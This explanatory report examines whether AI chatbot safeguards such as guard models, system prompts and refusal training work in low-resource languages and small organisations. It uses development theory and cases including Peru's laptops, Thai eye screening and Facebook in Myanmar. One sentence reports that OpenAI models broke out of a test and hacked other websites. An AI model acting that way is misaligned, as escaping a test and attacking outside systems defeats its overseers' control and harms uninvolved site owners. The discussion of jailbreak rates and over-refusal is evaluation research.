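# Do AI Safety Measures Transfer to Small Organisations and Non-Western Settings?

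## The safeguards, the deployers and what transfer means

A safeguard, or guardrail, is any measure meant to stop an AI system from causing harm. A few large companies design most chatbot safeguards and test them mainly in English. Clinics, charities, schools and small firms then rely on those safeguards in languages such as Hausa, Telugu or Quechua, often with little money and no engineer on staff. A safeguard transfers if it stays effective when the language, culture, organisation or infrastructure around it changes.

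The AI systems discussed here are built on large language models, programs that have learned from a vast body of text to produce text. The company that trains and offers the model is the provider, and whoever builds a service on it and offers that service to users is the deployer. *Designing Culturally Aligned AI Systems For Social Good in Non-Western Contexts* (Dennison, Jain and colleagues, 2026) examined eight non-profit deployments in seven countries. The smallest, a veterinary assistant for Indian farmers, had fewer than 500 users. The largest, a text-message service for mothers in Ghana, Kenya and Nigeria, had about 350,000, so "small" describes money and staff more than reach. One African developer told the researchers that many charities cannot match technology firms' salaries and struggle to hire AI specialists. Even these eight were fairly well off. Six had a technology company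 as a partner and the other two had their own developers, while a rural clinic that signs up for a chatbot by itself has neither.

These organisations can use the models for demanding work. Popken and Raman (2026), in *Building LLMs?*, interviewed 56 professionals in 24 countries and found that people in the Global South tended to use language models for more ambitious work than people in richer countries. Where institutions were already stretched, the models had begun to substitute for lawyers, teachers and journalists. When a safeguard fails in such a place, fewer people are there to catch the mistake.

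"Global South" and "non-Western" are loose labels. Carnegie Endowment (2024) preferred "Global Majority", arguing that the harms follow from inequality and lack of power and may also reach marginalised communities in Europe and North America. The places these labels cover also differ greatly, so a good result in Hindi is weak evidence about Oromo, which is spoken in Ethiopia. A manager at one farming service told Dennison and colleagues that models support many of India's major languages at least imperfectly, but that most do not support Oromo at all.

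### One message and the safeguards it meets

Suppose a charity in Rajasthan runs a WhatsApp chatbot for community health workers. A worker writes, in Hindi mixed with some English, that a pregnant woman has a bad headache and swollen hands, and asks which tablet to give her. These symptoms can be signs of a dangerous rise in blood pressure.

The message may first reach a guard model, a separate classifier that labels prompts or answers as safe or harmful. The second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) rates such filters as very effective against accidental harm and misuse, though they need extra computing power and some attacks get past them. A deployer can also train a classifier to detect emergencies and pass those messages to a nurse, a step known as escalation, which would be the right outcome for this message.

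If the message gets through, software searches a vetted set of documents, such as the state's maternal care guidelines, and gives the model the question along with the closest passages to answer from. This is called retrieval grounding. The charity chooses the documents, so a midwife who cannot program can still improve this safeguard. It helps little when the documents lack the right passage or the search misses it.

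The model also receives a system prompt, which is a set of standing instructions that comes before every conversation. The charity might write that the chatbot must never name a dose and must send anyone with danger signs to a clinic. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that the underlying model gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent predecessors. It also reports that the safety instructions in the system prompt of claude.ai, Anthropic's own chat website, improved the model's responses. A charity that connects its own software to the model writes its own system prompt, so it does not get those safety instructions unless it supplies similar ones.

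The next safeguard is whatever refusal training the provider gave the model. Refusal training teaches a model to decline harmful requests, and part of it involves inventing attacks and training the model to withstand them. Bengio and colleagues note that some researchers have found chatbots more likely to take harmful actions in languages that are scarce in their training data. But refusal training offers almost no protection in this case, because the health worker's question is innocent and the danger is a confident wrong answer.

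A second guard model or a doctor may check the reply before it goes out. Human review suits high-stakes work, but Bengio and colleagues point out that it is often impractical in chat services with millions of users, and that reviewers tend to trust a machine's output too much.

The provider also runs its own monitoring. According to *Behold Mythos!*, a news article on the release of Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's classifiers screen prompts to that model for cybersecurity, biology, chemistry, the copying of the model's abilities and the building of advanced AI. The company keeps business customers' data for 30 days. The classifiers target serious misuse and don't look for errors such as a wrong tablet for a pregnant woman in Rajasthan.

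How much of this a small organisation can change depends on how it accesses the model. It may use a hosted app, such as a chatbot website. It may use an API, which lets its own software send requests to the provider. Or it may download an open-weight model, whose learned parameters are public, and run it on machines it owns or rents.

| Safeguard | Who controls it in a hosted app | Who controls it through an API | Who controls it with open weights |
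|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | Provider | Provider, though some allow limited retraining | Deployer, if it can retrain the model |
| System prompt | Mostly the provider | Deployer | Deployer |
| Retrieval grounding | Provider, with the deployer's files where the app accepts them | Deployer | Deployer |
| Guard model | Provider | Provider, plus any the deployer adds | Deployer alone |
| Human review | Deployer's staff, outside the app | Deployer | Deployer |
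| Provider's monitoring | Provider | Provider | Nobody |

Open weights offer the most control in principle, but a charity without a machine-learning engineer can use little of it. Dennison and colleagues distinguish changes that leave the model as it is (new prompts, documents, filters) from changes to its parameters. Most of the teams they studied started by rewording prompts because this took few resources. For a small deployer, the practical question is therefore often how much safety it can add to a model it cannot retrain.

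### Four gaps

When a safeguard fails abroad, commentators tend to blame "context", which can mean at least four things, each with a different remedy. Richard Heeks, who studies digital projects in poorer countries, calls such problems "design-reality gaps", meaning mismatches between what a design assumes and the conditions where people use it.

Language is the most familiar obstacle to transfer. A low-resource language has little digital text and few tools for training or testing models, however many people speak it. Digital Watch's *Towards a Safer South Launching the Global South AI Safety Research Network*, an account of a launch event in February 2026, describes a model that translated a local expression for "waters have broken" as "thrown away water". An emergency classifier that works from such a translation will probably fail to detect that a woman is in labour. *Bridging the Multilingual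 Safety Divide* (2026) gives Hindi–English and Arabic–English as everyday examples of code-mixing, the use of two or more languages in one message, and points out that the benchmarks behind most safety filters rarely resemble such messages.

The cultural gap covers norms, laws and local facts, and it can persist after the language gap has closed. Indian law forbids telling parents the sex of a fetus, because of the history of sex-selective abortion. The developers of ASHABot, a WhatsApp chatbot used by Indian health workers, therefore added a filter that rejects questions about fetal sex. A model fluent in Hindi may refuse to explain bomb-making in Hindi and still answer these questions, which are harmless in most countries. The ban may even appear in its training data, but the model has no rule that the ban applies to this user. In that case, its refusal training works in Hindi but doesn't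 cover Indian law, and better translation would not help.

Organisational capacity here means having staff who notice when a system fails. When Rajasthan introduced LADO, a scheme that pays benefits to families with a baby girl, ASHABot at first could not answer questions about it because its documents did not mention the scheme. Staff with knowledge of the field found the gap through user feedback and message logs, and added the missing information. In an organisation with nobody to read the logs, the same software would have kept failing to answer these questions.

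Infrastructure means cost, connection and devices. UNDP's *Building Safer AI for All Languages* reports that using AI in low-resource languages can cost up to five times as much as equivalent use in English, and is also slower. Much of the cost difference arises because providers charge by the token, a fragment of a word, and software built around English splits other languages into more tokens. Running a guard model on every message adds to the bill. Grace Chege, a Kenyan researcher quoted in China Daily in February 2025, listed limited computing power, electricity shortages, a lack of funding and weak bargaining power over access to models among the obstacles to safety work in Africa. A safeguard that escalates cases to a nurse also fails if her phone has no signal.

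One gap can also make another harder to close. A charity can close a cultural gap with a filter, as ASHABot's developers did, but only if it has someone to write the filter and the money to run it.

### How researchers measure transfer

The basic measure is the unsafe response rate, the share of harmful test prompts to which a model gives a harmful answer. Papers also call it the attack success rate or jailbreak success rate. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets round a model's safeguards. If a model gives harmful answers to 4 of 100 harmful prompts in English and to 20 of the same prompts in Yoruba, the rates are 4% and 20%, and the 16-point gap measures the failure to transfer.

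That number can mislead, because a model that refused everything would score zero, the best possible result. Researchers therefore also measure over-refusal, which *Who Bridges Safety?* (2026) describes as the rejection of benign requests. The paper counts refusals on ordinary multilingual tasks and on XSTest, a set of harmless questions that sound alarming, such as how to kill a computer process. Over-refusal is itself a safety problem for the Rajasthan charity, because a maternal-health chatbot that declines to discuss bleeding may leave a woman without help.

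The origin of the prompts also matters. Many tests translate English prompts literally. To make a localised prompt, someone who knows the language and culture rewrites the request so that it asks for something harmful in that place, in words people there would use. Literal translation keeps the request constant, which makes languages easier to compare, but translated prompts can only reveal harms that someone thought of in English.

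Finally, another language model, known as a model judge, usually grades the answers, because there are thousands of them in a dozen languages. The judge may have the same weakness that the test is meant to measure. In the Yoruba example, a judge that missed a quarter of the harmful answers would report a rate of 15% instead of 20%, and the gap would shrink from 16 points to 11 even though the tested model had not changed.

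### The claim and its opposite

A survey of nearly 300 safety papers from 2020 to 2024 found that the work centred on English. This focus makes failures in other languages easier to miss, but the survey does not show how common those failures are.

The strong form of the claim is that safety designed in the West fails users elsewhere. Chandran (2026) makes nearly this claim in *AI Safety Is Designed in the West, and Failing Users Everywhere*, an article for Rest of World, a news site that covers technology outside the West. The article begins with OpenAI's decision in the summer of 2026 to pause training on a model, weeks after its models had broken out of a test and hacked other websites. The failures it describes elsewhere are more ordinary. One passage, reproduced in the blog post *AI companies are at risk of making Silicon Valley's harmful mistakes*, describes machine translation into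 Tigrinya, a language of about 9 million people in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, that turned smallpox into syphilis and intravenous antibiotics into "intravenous insecticides". This example didn't test a safeguard, but it shows the kind of translation error that one would have to catch.

In the same report, Elizabeth Orembo of the think tank Research ICT Africa went further, arguing that large companies concentrate on model risks such as deception and help with bioweapons, and neglect deployment risks such as discrimination, language failures and the lack of any way for affected people to seek redress. On this view, some safeguards are missing because nobody built them, not because they failed to transfer. *Bridging the Multilingual Safety Divide* makes the technical case that deployers in the Global South use off-the-shelf filters designed for English, and that English-only safety fixes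 often do not carry over to low-resource languages.

The opposite claim is that safety learned in English carries over. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, made a political version of this claim in July 2026, when he argued that safety will travel with the technology if countries agree on how to test AI systems, measure risk and assign responsibility. Orembo (2026) objected in *Why the Global AI Safety Agenda Cannot See African Harms* that this assumes countries agree on what safety is.

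It also has a technical form, supported by evidence. *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (2025) argues that models represent refusal in much the same way in every language in which they have had safety training. A follow-up, *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (2026), objects that the languages in that work came from varied families but did not vary enough in resources. Providers' own tests have a similar limit. In safety evaluations of Claude Mythos Preview published in April 2026 (Anthropic, 2026), the model's handling of harmful requests differed little across Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin and Russian, but all of these languages have a great deal of digital text. Two months earlier, in the system card for Claude Sonnet 4.6, Anthropic had compared a model's accuracy in English with its accuracy in several low-resource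 languages for the first time, but that comparison tested knowledge rather than refusal.

The two camps often have different harms in mind. Refusal tests mostly count answers to openly harmful requests, which would worry people in any country. Chandran's and Orembo's examples are mangled diagnoses and people with nowhere to complain, and a model could refuse every dangerous request in Tigrinya without preventing either.

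## Theories of why imported technology fails

Long before chatbots existed, governments and aid agencies were bringing computer systems into poorer countries, and many of those systems failed. Two theories from the field that studies such projects, information and communication technologies for development (ICT4D), bear on imported safeguards. Richard Heeks of the University of Manchester blames the design-reality gap, the mismatch between what a system's design assumes and the conditions where it is used. Kentaro Toyama, a computer scientist formerly at Microsoft, focuses on the people and institutions already in place. The two would often agree on why a project failed but not on what could have saved it.

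### The design-reality gap

The wider the gap, Heeks (2003), in *eGovernment in Africa*, argues, the likelier a project is to fail. He compares a design's assumptions with current conditions on seven dimensions, whose initials give the model its other name, ITPOSMO:

- Information: the data that the system stores and produces, and whether anyone wants it.
- Technology: hardware and software, along with the networks and electricity they need.
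- Processes: what users and others do in their work, including how they make decisions.
- Objectives and values: what the people involved want. Culture and politics enter here, and Heeks calls this the key dimension.
- Staffing and skills: how many people there are and what they can do.
- Management systems and structures: procedures and lines of authority.
- Other resources: mainly time and money.

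An assessor rates the gap on each dimension, for example as low, medium or high. Together, the ratings roughly rank the project's risk of failure but do not give a probability.

Heeks applied the model to an information system for a fisheries ministry in East Africa. The system's design reflected a scientific culture in which decisions follow from formal data. The ministry's decision makers relied instead on informal information and gut feeling, and the ministry had no structures to support strategic decisions. The decision makers ignored the information the system produced. An intranet for Johannesburg's city council fared better. It ran mainly on technology the council already had, gave users information they wanted, and served the political ambitions of senior councillors.

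Some gap between a system and its surroundings is necessary, because a system that matched them exactly would change nothing. Heeks therefore sees a trade-off in which bigger changes may bring bigger benefits but also a higher risk of failure. The same trade-off applies to safeguards, since a filter that caught only what a clinic's nurses already catch would fit in perfectly but add no safety.

In *Causes of E-Government Success and Failure* (2003), Heeks describes three situations in which large gaps are likely. A country-context gap opens when people in one country use a system built for another. This can happen without any Western export, since a system designed for New Delhi probably won't suit Johannesburg. Heeks also describes Western-educated African officials who bring Western assumptions into systems designed at home. A hard-soft gap opens when designers assume that an organisation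 runs rationally, though politics, emotion and culture govern much of what its members do. A private-public gap opens when a government body adopts software designed for businesses. A public clinic in Africa that installs an American company's content filter may well have all three gaps.

In *Failure, Success and Improvisation of Information Systems Projects in Developing Countries*, Heeks proposes local improvisation as the remedy. Local people change the system, or the way they work, until the two fit well enough. Designers can help by leaving some things unchanged. Heeks, Mundy and Salazar (1999), in *Why Health Care Information Systems Succeed or Fail*, call this "freezing" a dimension and describe a scheme that came close to it. ComputerLink connected 26 people with AIDS, in their homes, to one another and to an electronic encyclopaedia. It supported how patients already looked for information,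 ran on basic PCs and needed one nurse occasionally. Each patient used it about 300 times in six months.

### How often projects fail

Heeks's failure estimates are cited more widely than his model. In 2003 he estimated that 35% of e-government projects in developing countries were total failures, 50% were partial failures and 15% were successes. *Evaluation of Outcomes/Impacts on Good Governance* (2014) quotes these figures with his definitions. In a total failure, the system never goes into use or its users abandon it immediately. A partial failure misses major goals or has significant undesirable outcomes. In a success, most of the groups involved achieve their main goals without such outcomes.

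The evidence for these numbers is weak. Heeks himself wrote in *eGovernment in Africa* that the evidence was not strong and that even aid donors rarely seemed to produce evaluation reports. The paper also cites his survey of eleven African projects, of which two failed totally, nine failed partially and none succeeded. Those rates of 18%, 82% and 0% differ from the 35%, 50% and 15% above, and eleven projects are too few to establish general rates. In a later paper, *Health information systems*, Heeks also judged the evidence on success and failure rates in health care to be weak.

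The estimate was one academic's hedged guess, but through repetition it appears to have become known as a World Bank finding. In 2004 Robert Schware, an informatics specialist at the World Bank, gave the same three figures at a seminar in Bangalore, and Rediff's *85% e-gov plans have failed* (2004) reported them as the World Bank's estimate. Governance Now, an Indian publication, credits them to "a World Bank study".

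Schware also told the seminar that statistics on failed projects in the United States and Europe were equally sad. An article in The Conversation says that 30% of digital government projects fail totally and 50–60% fail partially, and that the problem is not limited to the developing world. These figures are close to Heeks's, but the match may be partly coincidence, because the article counts exceeded budgets and missed deadlines as partial failures, while Heeks counts missed goals.

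Individual cases from rich countries support the same conclusion. Heeks and colleagues describe the London Ambulance Service's computerised dispatch system, which broke down within hours of being introduced and left paramedics unable to reach emergencies in time. They also scored an expert system for bowel examinations at a British hospital and found a sizeable gap on six of the seven dimensions. The hospital abandoned the pilot.

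None of this shows that poor countries are especially prone to failure. A more recent review, *Success and failure of ICT for economic development (ICT4EcD) projects* (2025), reports that such projects still seem to fail more often than they succeed, but it analysed 20 articles and covered only the Global South, so it offers no comparison with richer countries. The harm from failure may differ between rich and poor countries more than the failure rate does, because, as Heeks points out, wasted money and skilled labour are harder to replace where both are scarce. The 85% figure is therefore not a sound estimate of how often safeguards will fail when moved to another country. Heeks's model is more useful here than his numbers, and it applies as much to a hospital in Britain as to a ministry in East Africa.

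### Technology as an amplifier

Toyama (2011), in *Technology as Amplifier in International Development*, argues that technology multiplies what people already intend and are able to do, rather than adding a fixed benefit wherever it is installed. Suppose one clinic reaches 40 emergencies a year in time and another reaches 5. A tool that added 20 to each would leave the difference at 35, but a tool that doubled each clinic's reach would widen it to 70. Doubling would not help a clinic that reached nobody. Technology also multiplies the damage done by people with bad intent, such as a corrupt official.

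Toyama gives three reasons why better-off people gain more from technology. The first is access, because technology costs money to buy and maintain and companies design for customers who can pay. The second is capacity. In Toyama's example, an academic and a very poor farmer each have an internet-connected PC and 24 hours to raise money for charity. The academic would raise far more, thanks to education, contacts and self-confidence. The third is motivation. Many projects expected villagers to use computers for study or health advice but found them watching films, which Toyama considers no stranger than an office worker doing the same after a long day.

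Toyama's main evidence comes from telecentres, public computer centres that aid agencies, companies and governments set up in poor villages. Most could not cover their running costs, by one estimate over $100 a month in a typical rural area. The few that did well almost always had a devoted non-profit or a talented entrepreneur behind them. Public computers in American libraries do seem to benefit poorer users, and Toyama attributes the difference to basic education and stronger institutions. That comparison is suggestive at best, because libraries also differ from village kiosks in other ways, such as already having a building and a budget.

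Toyama names Heeks among the critics whose frameworks list everything that can go wrong with a project. He accepts that such details matter but doubts that fixing them is enough, and he is equally sceptical of "appropriate" and "participatory" design. He thinks even excellent design cannot make up for a shortage of people, and he objects to schemes such as One Laptop per Child for the same reason. He advises finding organisations that already do good work and giving them the technology. The World Bank's *Technophiles, beware* quotes him applying this to Digital Green, a project that spreads farming advice by video. He writes that the number of groups that already advise farmers well limits the project's reach, and that more camcorders would not change that. *Technological Amplification in International Development*, the summary of a later talk on the same thesis, goes further and advises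 avoiding technology in some settings.

### What each theory predicts for a safeguard

On Heeks's model, an imported safeguard should lose effect roughly in proportion to the gap between its design and local conditions. Even a rich private hospital would get less protection from an imported filter if its patients wrote in a language the designers never considered. Narrowing the gap should help, for example by translating the filter's training examples or rewriting its rules to fit local law. Staff shortages are another gap, which designers can close by building a filter that needs less attention from staff.

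According to Toyama's thesis, how much an organisation gains from a technology depends mainly on its own competence. A clinic that already follows up worrying messages will benefit even from a clumsy English-language filter, because its staff will notice what it misses and work around it, while a clinic where nobody follows up will gain little from even an excellent one. If a company gave the same filter to every clinic in a country, the gap in safety between good and bad clinics should therefore grow.

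An experiment could test Heeks's account against Toyama's. Researchers would give half of the well-staffed clinics and half of the badly staffed ones the original English filter, and give the rest a version adapted to the local language and the clinics' routines. Heeks's account implies that the adapted version should help both groups, while Toyama's implies a large gain in the well-staffed clinics and hardly any in the others. The researchers would have to count patients who got the right care. If they counted only the harmful messages the filter caught, the two groups might look identical, because software can flag an emergency equally well whether or not anyone acts on the flag.

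The theories also suggest different ways to spend a small grant. Heeks's model supports paying someone to adapt the filter. Toyama would probably pay for another nurse, or give the filter to a different clinic.

Toyama's amplification thesis, however, applies to some safeguards better than others. Escalation depends entirely on the person who receives the message, but a filter that stops a chatbot from recommending a dangerous dose prevents that harm even when the clinic is empty, although the patient still has no answer. Toyama wrote about tools that people must choose to use, and a safeguard that runs automatically is a partial exception to his thesis.

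### Scoring a filter for a district clinic

Suppose a district clinic in northern Nigeria runs a chatbot for patients, and an American company's content filter checks every question and answer. The company built and tested the filter in English. The clinic, the filter and the scores below are hypothetical. Low counts as 1, medium as 2 and high as 3, so the seven scores can add up to anything from 7 to 21.

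| Dimension | What the designers assumed | What the clinic has | Illustrative score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information | Messages in English, with openly dangerous requests | Hausa mixed with English, where the usual danger is a wrong medical answer | 3 |
| Technology | A steady internet connection | A connection that drops several times a week | 2 |
| Processes | A reviewer checks blocked messages within minutes | A nurse looks at the phone between patients, sometimes the next day | 3 |
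| Objectives and values | Customers want all sexual content blocked | Patients need frank answers about contraception and bleeding | 3 |
| Staffing and skills | An engineer tunes the filter | No engineer, but a clerk who can use a spreadsheet | 3 |
| Management systems and structures | One person has the authority to change the filter | The district health office supervises staff and medicines but not software | 2 |
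| Other resources | The fee per message is trivial | The fee competes with fuel for the clinic's motorbike | 2 |

The total is 18 out of 21, which indicates a high risk of failure on Heeks's model. Suppose the clinic then improvises. The nurse and the clerk list the Hausa phrases that patients use for danger signs in a spreadsheet, which the chatbot's software checks first. That lowers the scores for information and staffing to 2 each. They also have the filter's sexual-content category switched off, which lowers the score for objectives and values to 1. Every blocked message now triggers a fixed reply telling the patient to come in or phone, so nobody has to review messages within minutes, and the score for processes falls to 1. These changes reduce the total to 12 without altering the filter's underlying model.

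The total can hide a serious gap in one dimension. A clinic that scored 3 for its connection and 1 on everything else would have a reassuring total of 9, but whenever the connection dropped, its chatbot would either stop responding or answer without a filter. Adding the scores also gives objectives and values, Heeks's key dimension, no more weight than the connection. The scores are also judgements, and an assessor who had never watched the nurse at work might easily have given processes a 1 at the start.

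Toyama would point to the staff who did the improvising. Every improvement in the example took a nurse who knew the danger signs and a clerk with a spare afternoon, and a clinic without them would have stayed at 18. Heeks partly concedes this when he writes that African project leaders must be competent and confident enough to demand designs that fit, which means his remedy for poor fit depends on the capacity that Toyama says is scarce.

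### Explaining failure after the event

Critics can fairly object that anyone who knows a project failed can find a gap to blame. *E-Government Information Systems (IS) Project Failure in Developing Countries*, a review that applied the seven dimensions to past failures, arrived at 18 causal factors and 181 root causes, which is enough to explain almost any failure.

Some researchers find the model incomplete even as an explanation. In *The Origins of Failure*, Masiero uses the software that manages ration cards in the Indian state of Kerala to examine systems that seem to match their users' view of reality but still disappoint the main people involved. Masiero proposes a further model that traces the causes behind each gap. *Assessment of e-government projects*, an article on large Indian systems, calls gap analysis useful but inadequate for the complexity of those systems.

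Heeks did mean people to use the model in advance. His *Most eGovernment-for-Development Projects Fail* (2003) gives a step-by-step guide to finding and reducing risks, with a real case. Lessa, Negash and Belachew, in *Steering e-Government Projects from Failure to Success*, went further towards answering the objection by applying the model midway through a project, a land-records system in an Ethiopian city. The system had made land information quicker and simpler to retrieve, but the city had only partly implemented it, and officials sometimes bypassed it for personal gain. Data from four groups of stakeholders showed more serious gaps in management, staffing, and objectives and values than in some parts of the system itself. The researchers used these findings to draw up an action plan while the city could still act on it.

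The model can guide repairs while a project is still running. But the researchers already knew that the system was partly failing when they scored it, so the study did not test a forecast. To test one, researchers would have to score many projects before launch and then see which ones fail. Toyama's thesis needs the same kind of test, because it is easy to identify a telecentre's dedicated champion once the telecentre has survived.

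Another Ethiopian project casts doubt on the totals. In *Lessons Learned from an e-Government Implementation* (2012), the same three researchers examined a project they considered a success. Its gaps were higher than those of the troubled land-records system on five of the seven dimensions, including technology, staffing, and objectives and values, and lower only on processes and management. Management was also among the land-records system's more serious gaps. Two projects cannot establish a rule, but they give the Nigerian clinic reason to worry less about its total and to decide early who is in charge of the filter.

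## Field evidence from earlier technology transfers

Researchers have followed a few technology transfers closely enough to say what worked, what failed and for whom. The closest precedent for a chatbot's safeguards is Facebook's attempt to moderate posts in Myanmar and Ethiopia. Randomised trials of school laptops in Peru and of an AI business adviser in Kenya are further from the subject but give stronger evidence, because the technology was assigned at random. An eye-screening system that Google took to Thailand and India falls in between. It had its own safety check, and researchers watched nurses use it.

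### Laptops in Peru

A team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology announced One Laptop per Child in 2005, promising a $100 laptop for children in poor regions. Governments paid about $200 each. Peru took 902,000 laptops, more than any other country, when it was spending about $438 a year on each primary school pupil.

In *Technology and Child Development*, Cristia, Ibarrarán and colleagues (2012) reported the first large randomised trial of the programme, in which 209 small rural schools received laptops and 110 served as controls. After about 15 months, the laptop schools had 1.18 computers per pupil, against 0.12 in the control schools, and 82% of their pupils had used a computer at school in the previous week, against 26%. Average maths and language scores were practically the same, only 0.003 standard deviations higher in the laptop schools (a standard deviation measures how widely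 pupils' scores spread). The results ruled out a gain of more than 0.11 standard deviations. Pupils in the laptop schools did slightly better on tests of reasoning, verbal fluency and processing speed, by about five months of normal progress, but this difference was only weakly significant.

The laptops came with 39 applications and about 200 books. Hardly any of the software covered the maths or language curriculum, and teachers had no clear instructions on which activities to use in each lesson. The programme's founders also expected children to own the laptops and take them home. Peru's government would not replace broken or stolen laptops, so some head teachers kept them at school, and some parents preferred this because they feared having to pay. Only about 40% of pupils had taken a laptop home in the week before the survey.

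Fifteen months may be too short for teachers to learn to use a new tool, so *Laptops in the Long-Run* (Cueto, Beuermann and colleagues, 2024) followed another 531 schools from the same programme, 296 with laptops and 235 without, using records up to 2019. Second-grade test scores showed no improvement in any year up to 2016, and the researchers could rule out average gains above 0.05 standard deviations in maths and 0.03 in reading. The share of pupils moving up a grade each year fell by 1 percentage point. Pupils also seemed about 2 points less likely to finish primary school on time, but the same researchers' later summary, *The Effects of the One Laptop per Child Program in Peru* (2026), calls that estimate too imprecise to rule out no effect.

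A survey of 140 of these schools in 2013 helps explain the result. Teachers were supposed to get 40 hours of training, and those in laptop schools were 35 percentage points more likely to report having had some. Yet they were no better with computers than other teachers, and they used computers in class for only 0.8 hours a week more. Pupils became much better at operating this particular laptop, but the earlier gain in general cognitive skills did not reappear.

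The effects of some technologies do grow with time. Cueto and colleagues cite a non-randomised study of Peruvian schools that got internet access, where gains in test scores grew from 0.02–0.03 standard deviations after one year to 0.06–0.11 after five. The laptops produced no such growth.

The trial didn't test safeguards, but it shows the risk of measuring only whether a technology has been delivered. By the end of 2009 the laptop schools had roughly one machine for every pupil, and an official who counted machines would have declared the programme a success. Counting the clinics that have installed a safety filter would likewise not show whether the filter protects anyone.

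### Eye screening in Thailand

Diabetes can damage the retina and cause blindness if nobody catches the damage early. Thailand had about 4.5 million people with diabetes and only 200 retinal specialists, according to the MIT Technology Review article *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab*. Nurses photographed patients' eyes and sent the images to a specialist elsewhere. *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (Beede, Baylor and colleagues, 2020) found that nurses often emailed several weeks' worth of normal-looking images in one batch, then waited another week or two for the results.

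Google's system could in principle give a result in under ten minutes, with more than 90% accuracy. Over eight months, Beede and her colleagues repeatedly visited 11 clinics that were trying it, where they observed and interviewed nurses.

The trouble began because the system rejected any image below a set standard of quality. Google had trained the model on high-quality scans, and a blurred or dark photograph may hide the damage the model is meant to detect. Rejecting these images seemed a sensible precaution, because a patient wrongly given an "all clear" could lose their sight.

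The clinics could not reliably produce such images. Nurses were screening dozens of patients an hour, often in poor lighting. *From Proof of Concept to Production* mentions clinics that took the pictures with the ceiling lights on. Bright light shrinks the pupil, which leaves the camera a smaller opening to photograph through. The system rejected more than a fifth of the images.

Under the study's rules, each patient whose image was rejected was referred to a specialist at another clinic on another day, which was hard for people who had no car or could not easily miss work. Nurses were frustrated when they could see no sign of disease in the rejected image. Some spent time retaking or editing photographs, and one nurse who could not get a clean picture took two partial ones and wanted a diagnosis from the pair. A specialist might have accepted the pair, but the software could not.

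The internet connection made the delays worse, because each image had to be uploaded to Google's servers before the model could analyse it. One nurse said that patients had been waiting since 6 a.m. and that the clinic had screened only ten of them in the first two hours.

Beede and colleagues describe a tension between the model's standards for image quality and the images that clinics with few resources can supply. Rejecting images that fell short kept the system from guessing, but it burdened patients and nurses. In a chatbot, this would be called over-refusal. A laboratory test of accuracy would not have shown the problem, because the model may be right about every image it accepts.

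The remedy was mostly a change in how people worked. *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center* (Beede, 2020) reports that the team stopped referring these patients automatically and first had eye specialists review the rejected images alongside the patients' medical records. This spared patients unnecessary journeys but used some of the specialist time that the system was supposed to save.

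Okolo (2020), in *AI in the "Real World"*, argues that nurses and patients could have warned Google about these problems if the company had studied the clinics properly before deploying the system. Some of the problems were certainly foreseeable. *Influence of Different Types of Retinal Cameras* classed 20.9% of 19,408 Thai screening images as ungradable, so a rejection rate of about a fifth was not peculiar to these 11 clinics. In Google's defence, it tested the system in a small number of clinics, under medical supervision, and published what went wrong.

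The model's diagnostic accuracy transferred better than the workflow did. *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues, 2022) analysed 7,651 patients at nine Thai primary care sites. The system detected 91.4% of sight-threatening cases, while the regional specialists who checked its results detected 84.8%. Both correctly cleared about 95% of the patients without such disease. The nurses were annoyed for reasons that these accuracy figures do not cover.

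### The same system in India

Aravind Eye Hospitals, a large Indian hospital group, began working with Google and its sister company Verily in 2018. Their AI system for detecting diabetic retinopathy has since screened more than 600,000 people in Tamil Nadu. In *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India*, Brant, Singh and colleagues (2025) checked its accuracy by taking a random sample of images about once a quarter and having three ophthalmologists grade each one. Across 4,537 images from 45 sites, the system identified 97.0% of the severe cases and correctly cleared 96.4% of the others. It underrated four severe cases as moderate, but moderate disease also triggers a referral, so it still flagged all 146 patients who most needed a doctor.

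These results are good, but many of the researchers worked for Google or Verily. The study also included only images on which all three graders agreed, which probably removed some of the hardest ones. None of the 146 severe cases was missed, but the true miss rate could still be about 2%.

The Indian system still rejected 20.9% of the images as ungradable, while the human graders rejected 13.1%. Among patients over 60, the system rejected almost a third of images. The accuracy figures above exclude rejected images.

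The main difference was what Aravind had arranged around the software. Staff took up to three photographs of each eye, and if none was usable, they gave the patient drops to widen the pupils and tried again. At the group's small vision centres, technicians examined patients and an ophthalmologist reviewed the cases by video or phone. At its hospitals, an ophthalmologist still examined every patient in full. Google had also included images from Indian hospitals when it developed the model, and someone checked every quarter that the system still worked.

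This comparison of two programmes is not an experiment, so it cannot show which of these differences mattered most. It fits Heeks's account, because Aravind's routines closed part of the design-reality gap, and it fits Toyama's at least as well, because a strong eye hospital got strong results. A rural clinic with neither the eye drops nor the ophthalmologist could buy the same software and get the same outcome as the Thai programme.

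### Facebook in Myanmar and Ethiopia

Social-media moderation resembles chatbot safety more closely than eye screening does. A company writes rules, trains software to detect violations and employs people to judge difficult cases, and all of these depend on language. By the mid-2010s, Facebook was the main way people in Myanmar used the internet. In 2017 the army drove more than 700,000 Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority, into Bangladesh, after hatred of them had spread on the site for years. The UN's fact-finding mission concluded in 2018 that Facebook's response had been "slow and ineffective".

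Facebook's rules already banned such posts, but the company lacked the means to apply them in Burmese. A Reuters investigation reported in August 2018 that only two of the people reviewing posts for Facebook in early 2015 could speak the language. The reporters also used Facebook's own tool to translate a Burmese post that called for killing all the Muslims in Myanmar. The English translation said something about not having a rainbow, so a reviewer who relied on it would have left the post up.

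Text encoding was another obstacle. Most phones in Myanmar used Zawgyi, a local way of encoding Burmese letters, while most software expected the international standard, Unicode. The same word could therefore reach a classifier as two different strings of characters, and an engineer who tested only with Unicode text would have missed the problem.

In November 2018 Facebook published an assessment it had commissioned from the consultancy BSR, and admitted that before that year it had not done enough in Myanmar. By then it had hired about 100 Burmese speakers. The company said its systems had found 63% of the hate speech it acted on there in the third quarter of 2018 before any user reported it, up from 13% at the end of 2017. The increase shows progress in detection, but the percentages cover only posts that Facebook caught, and the number it missed is unknown.

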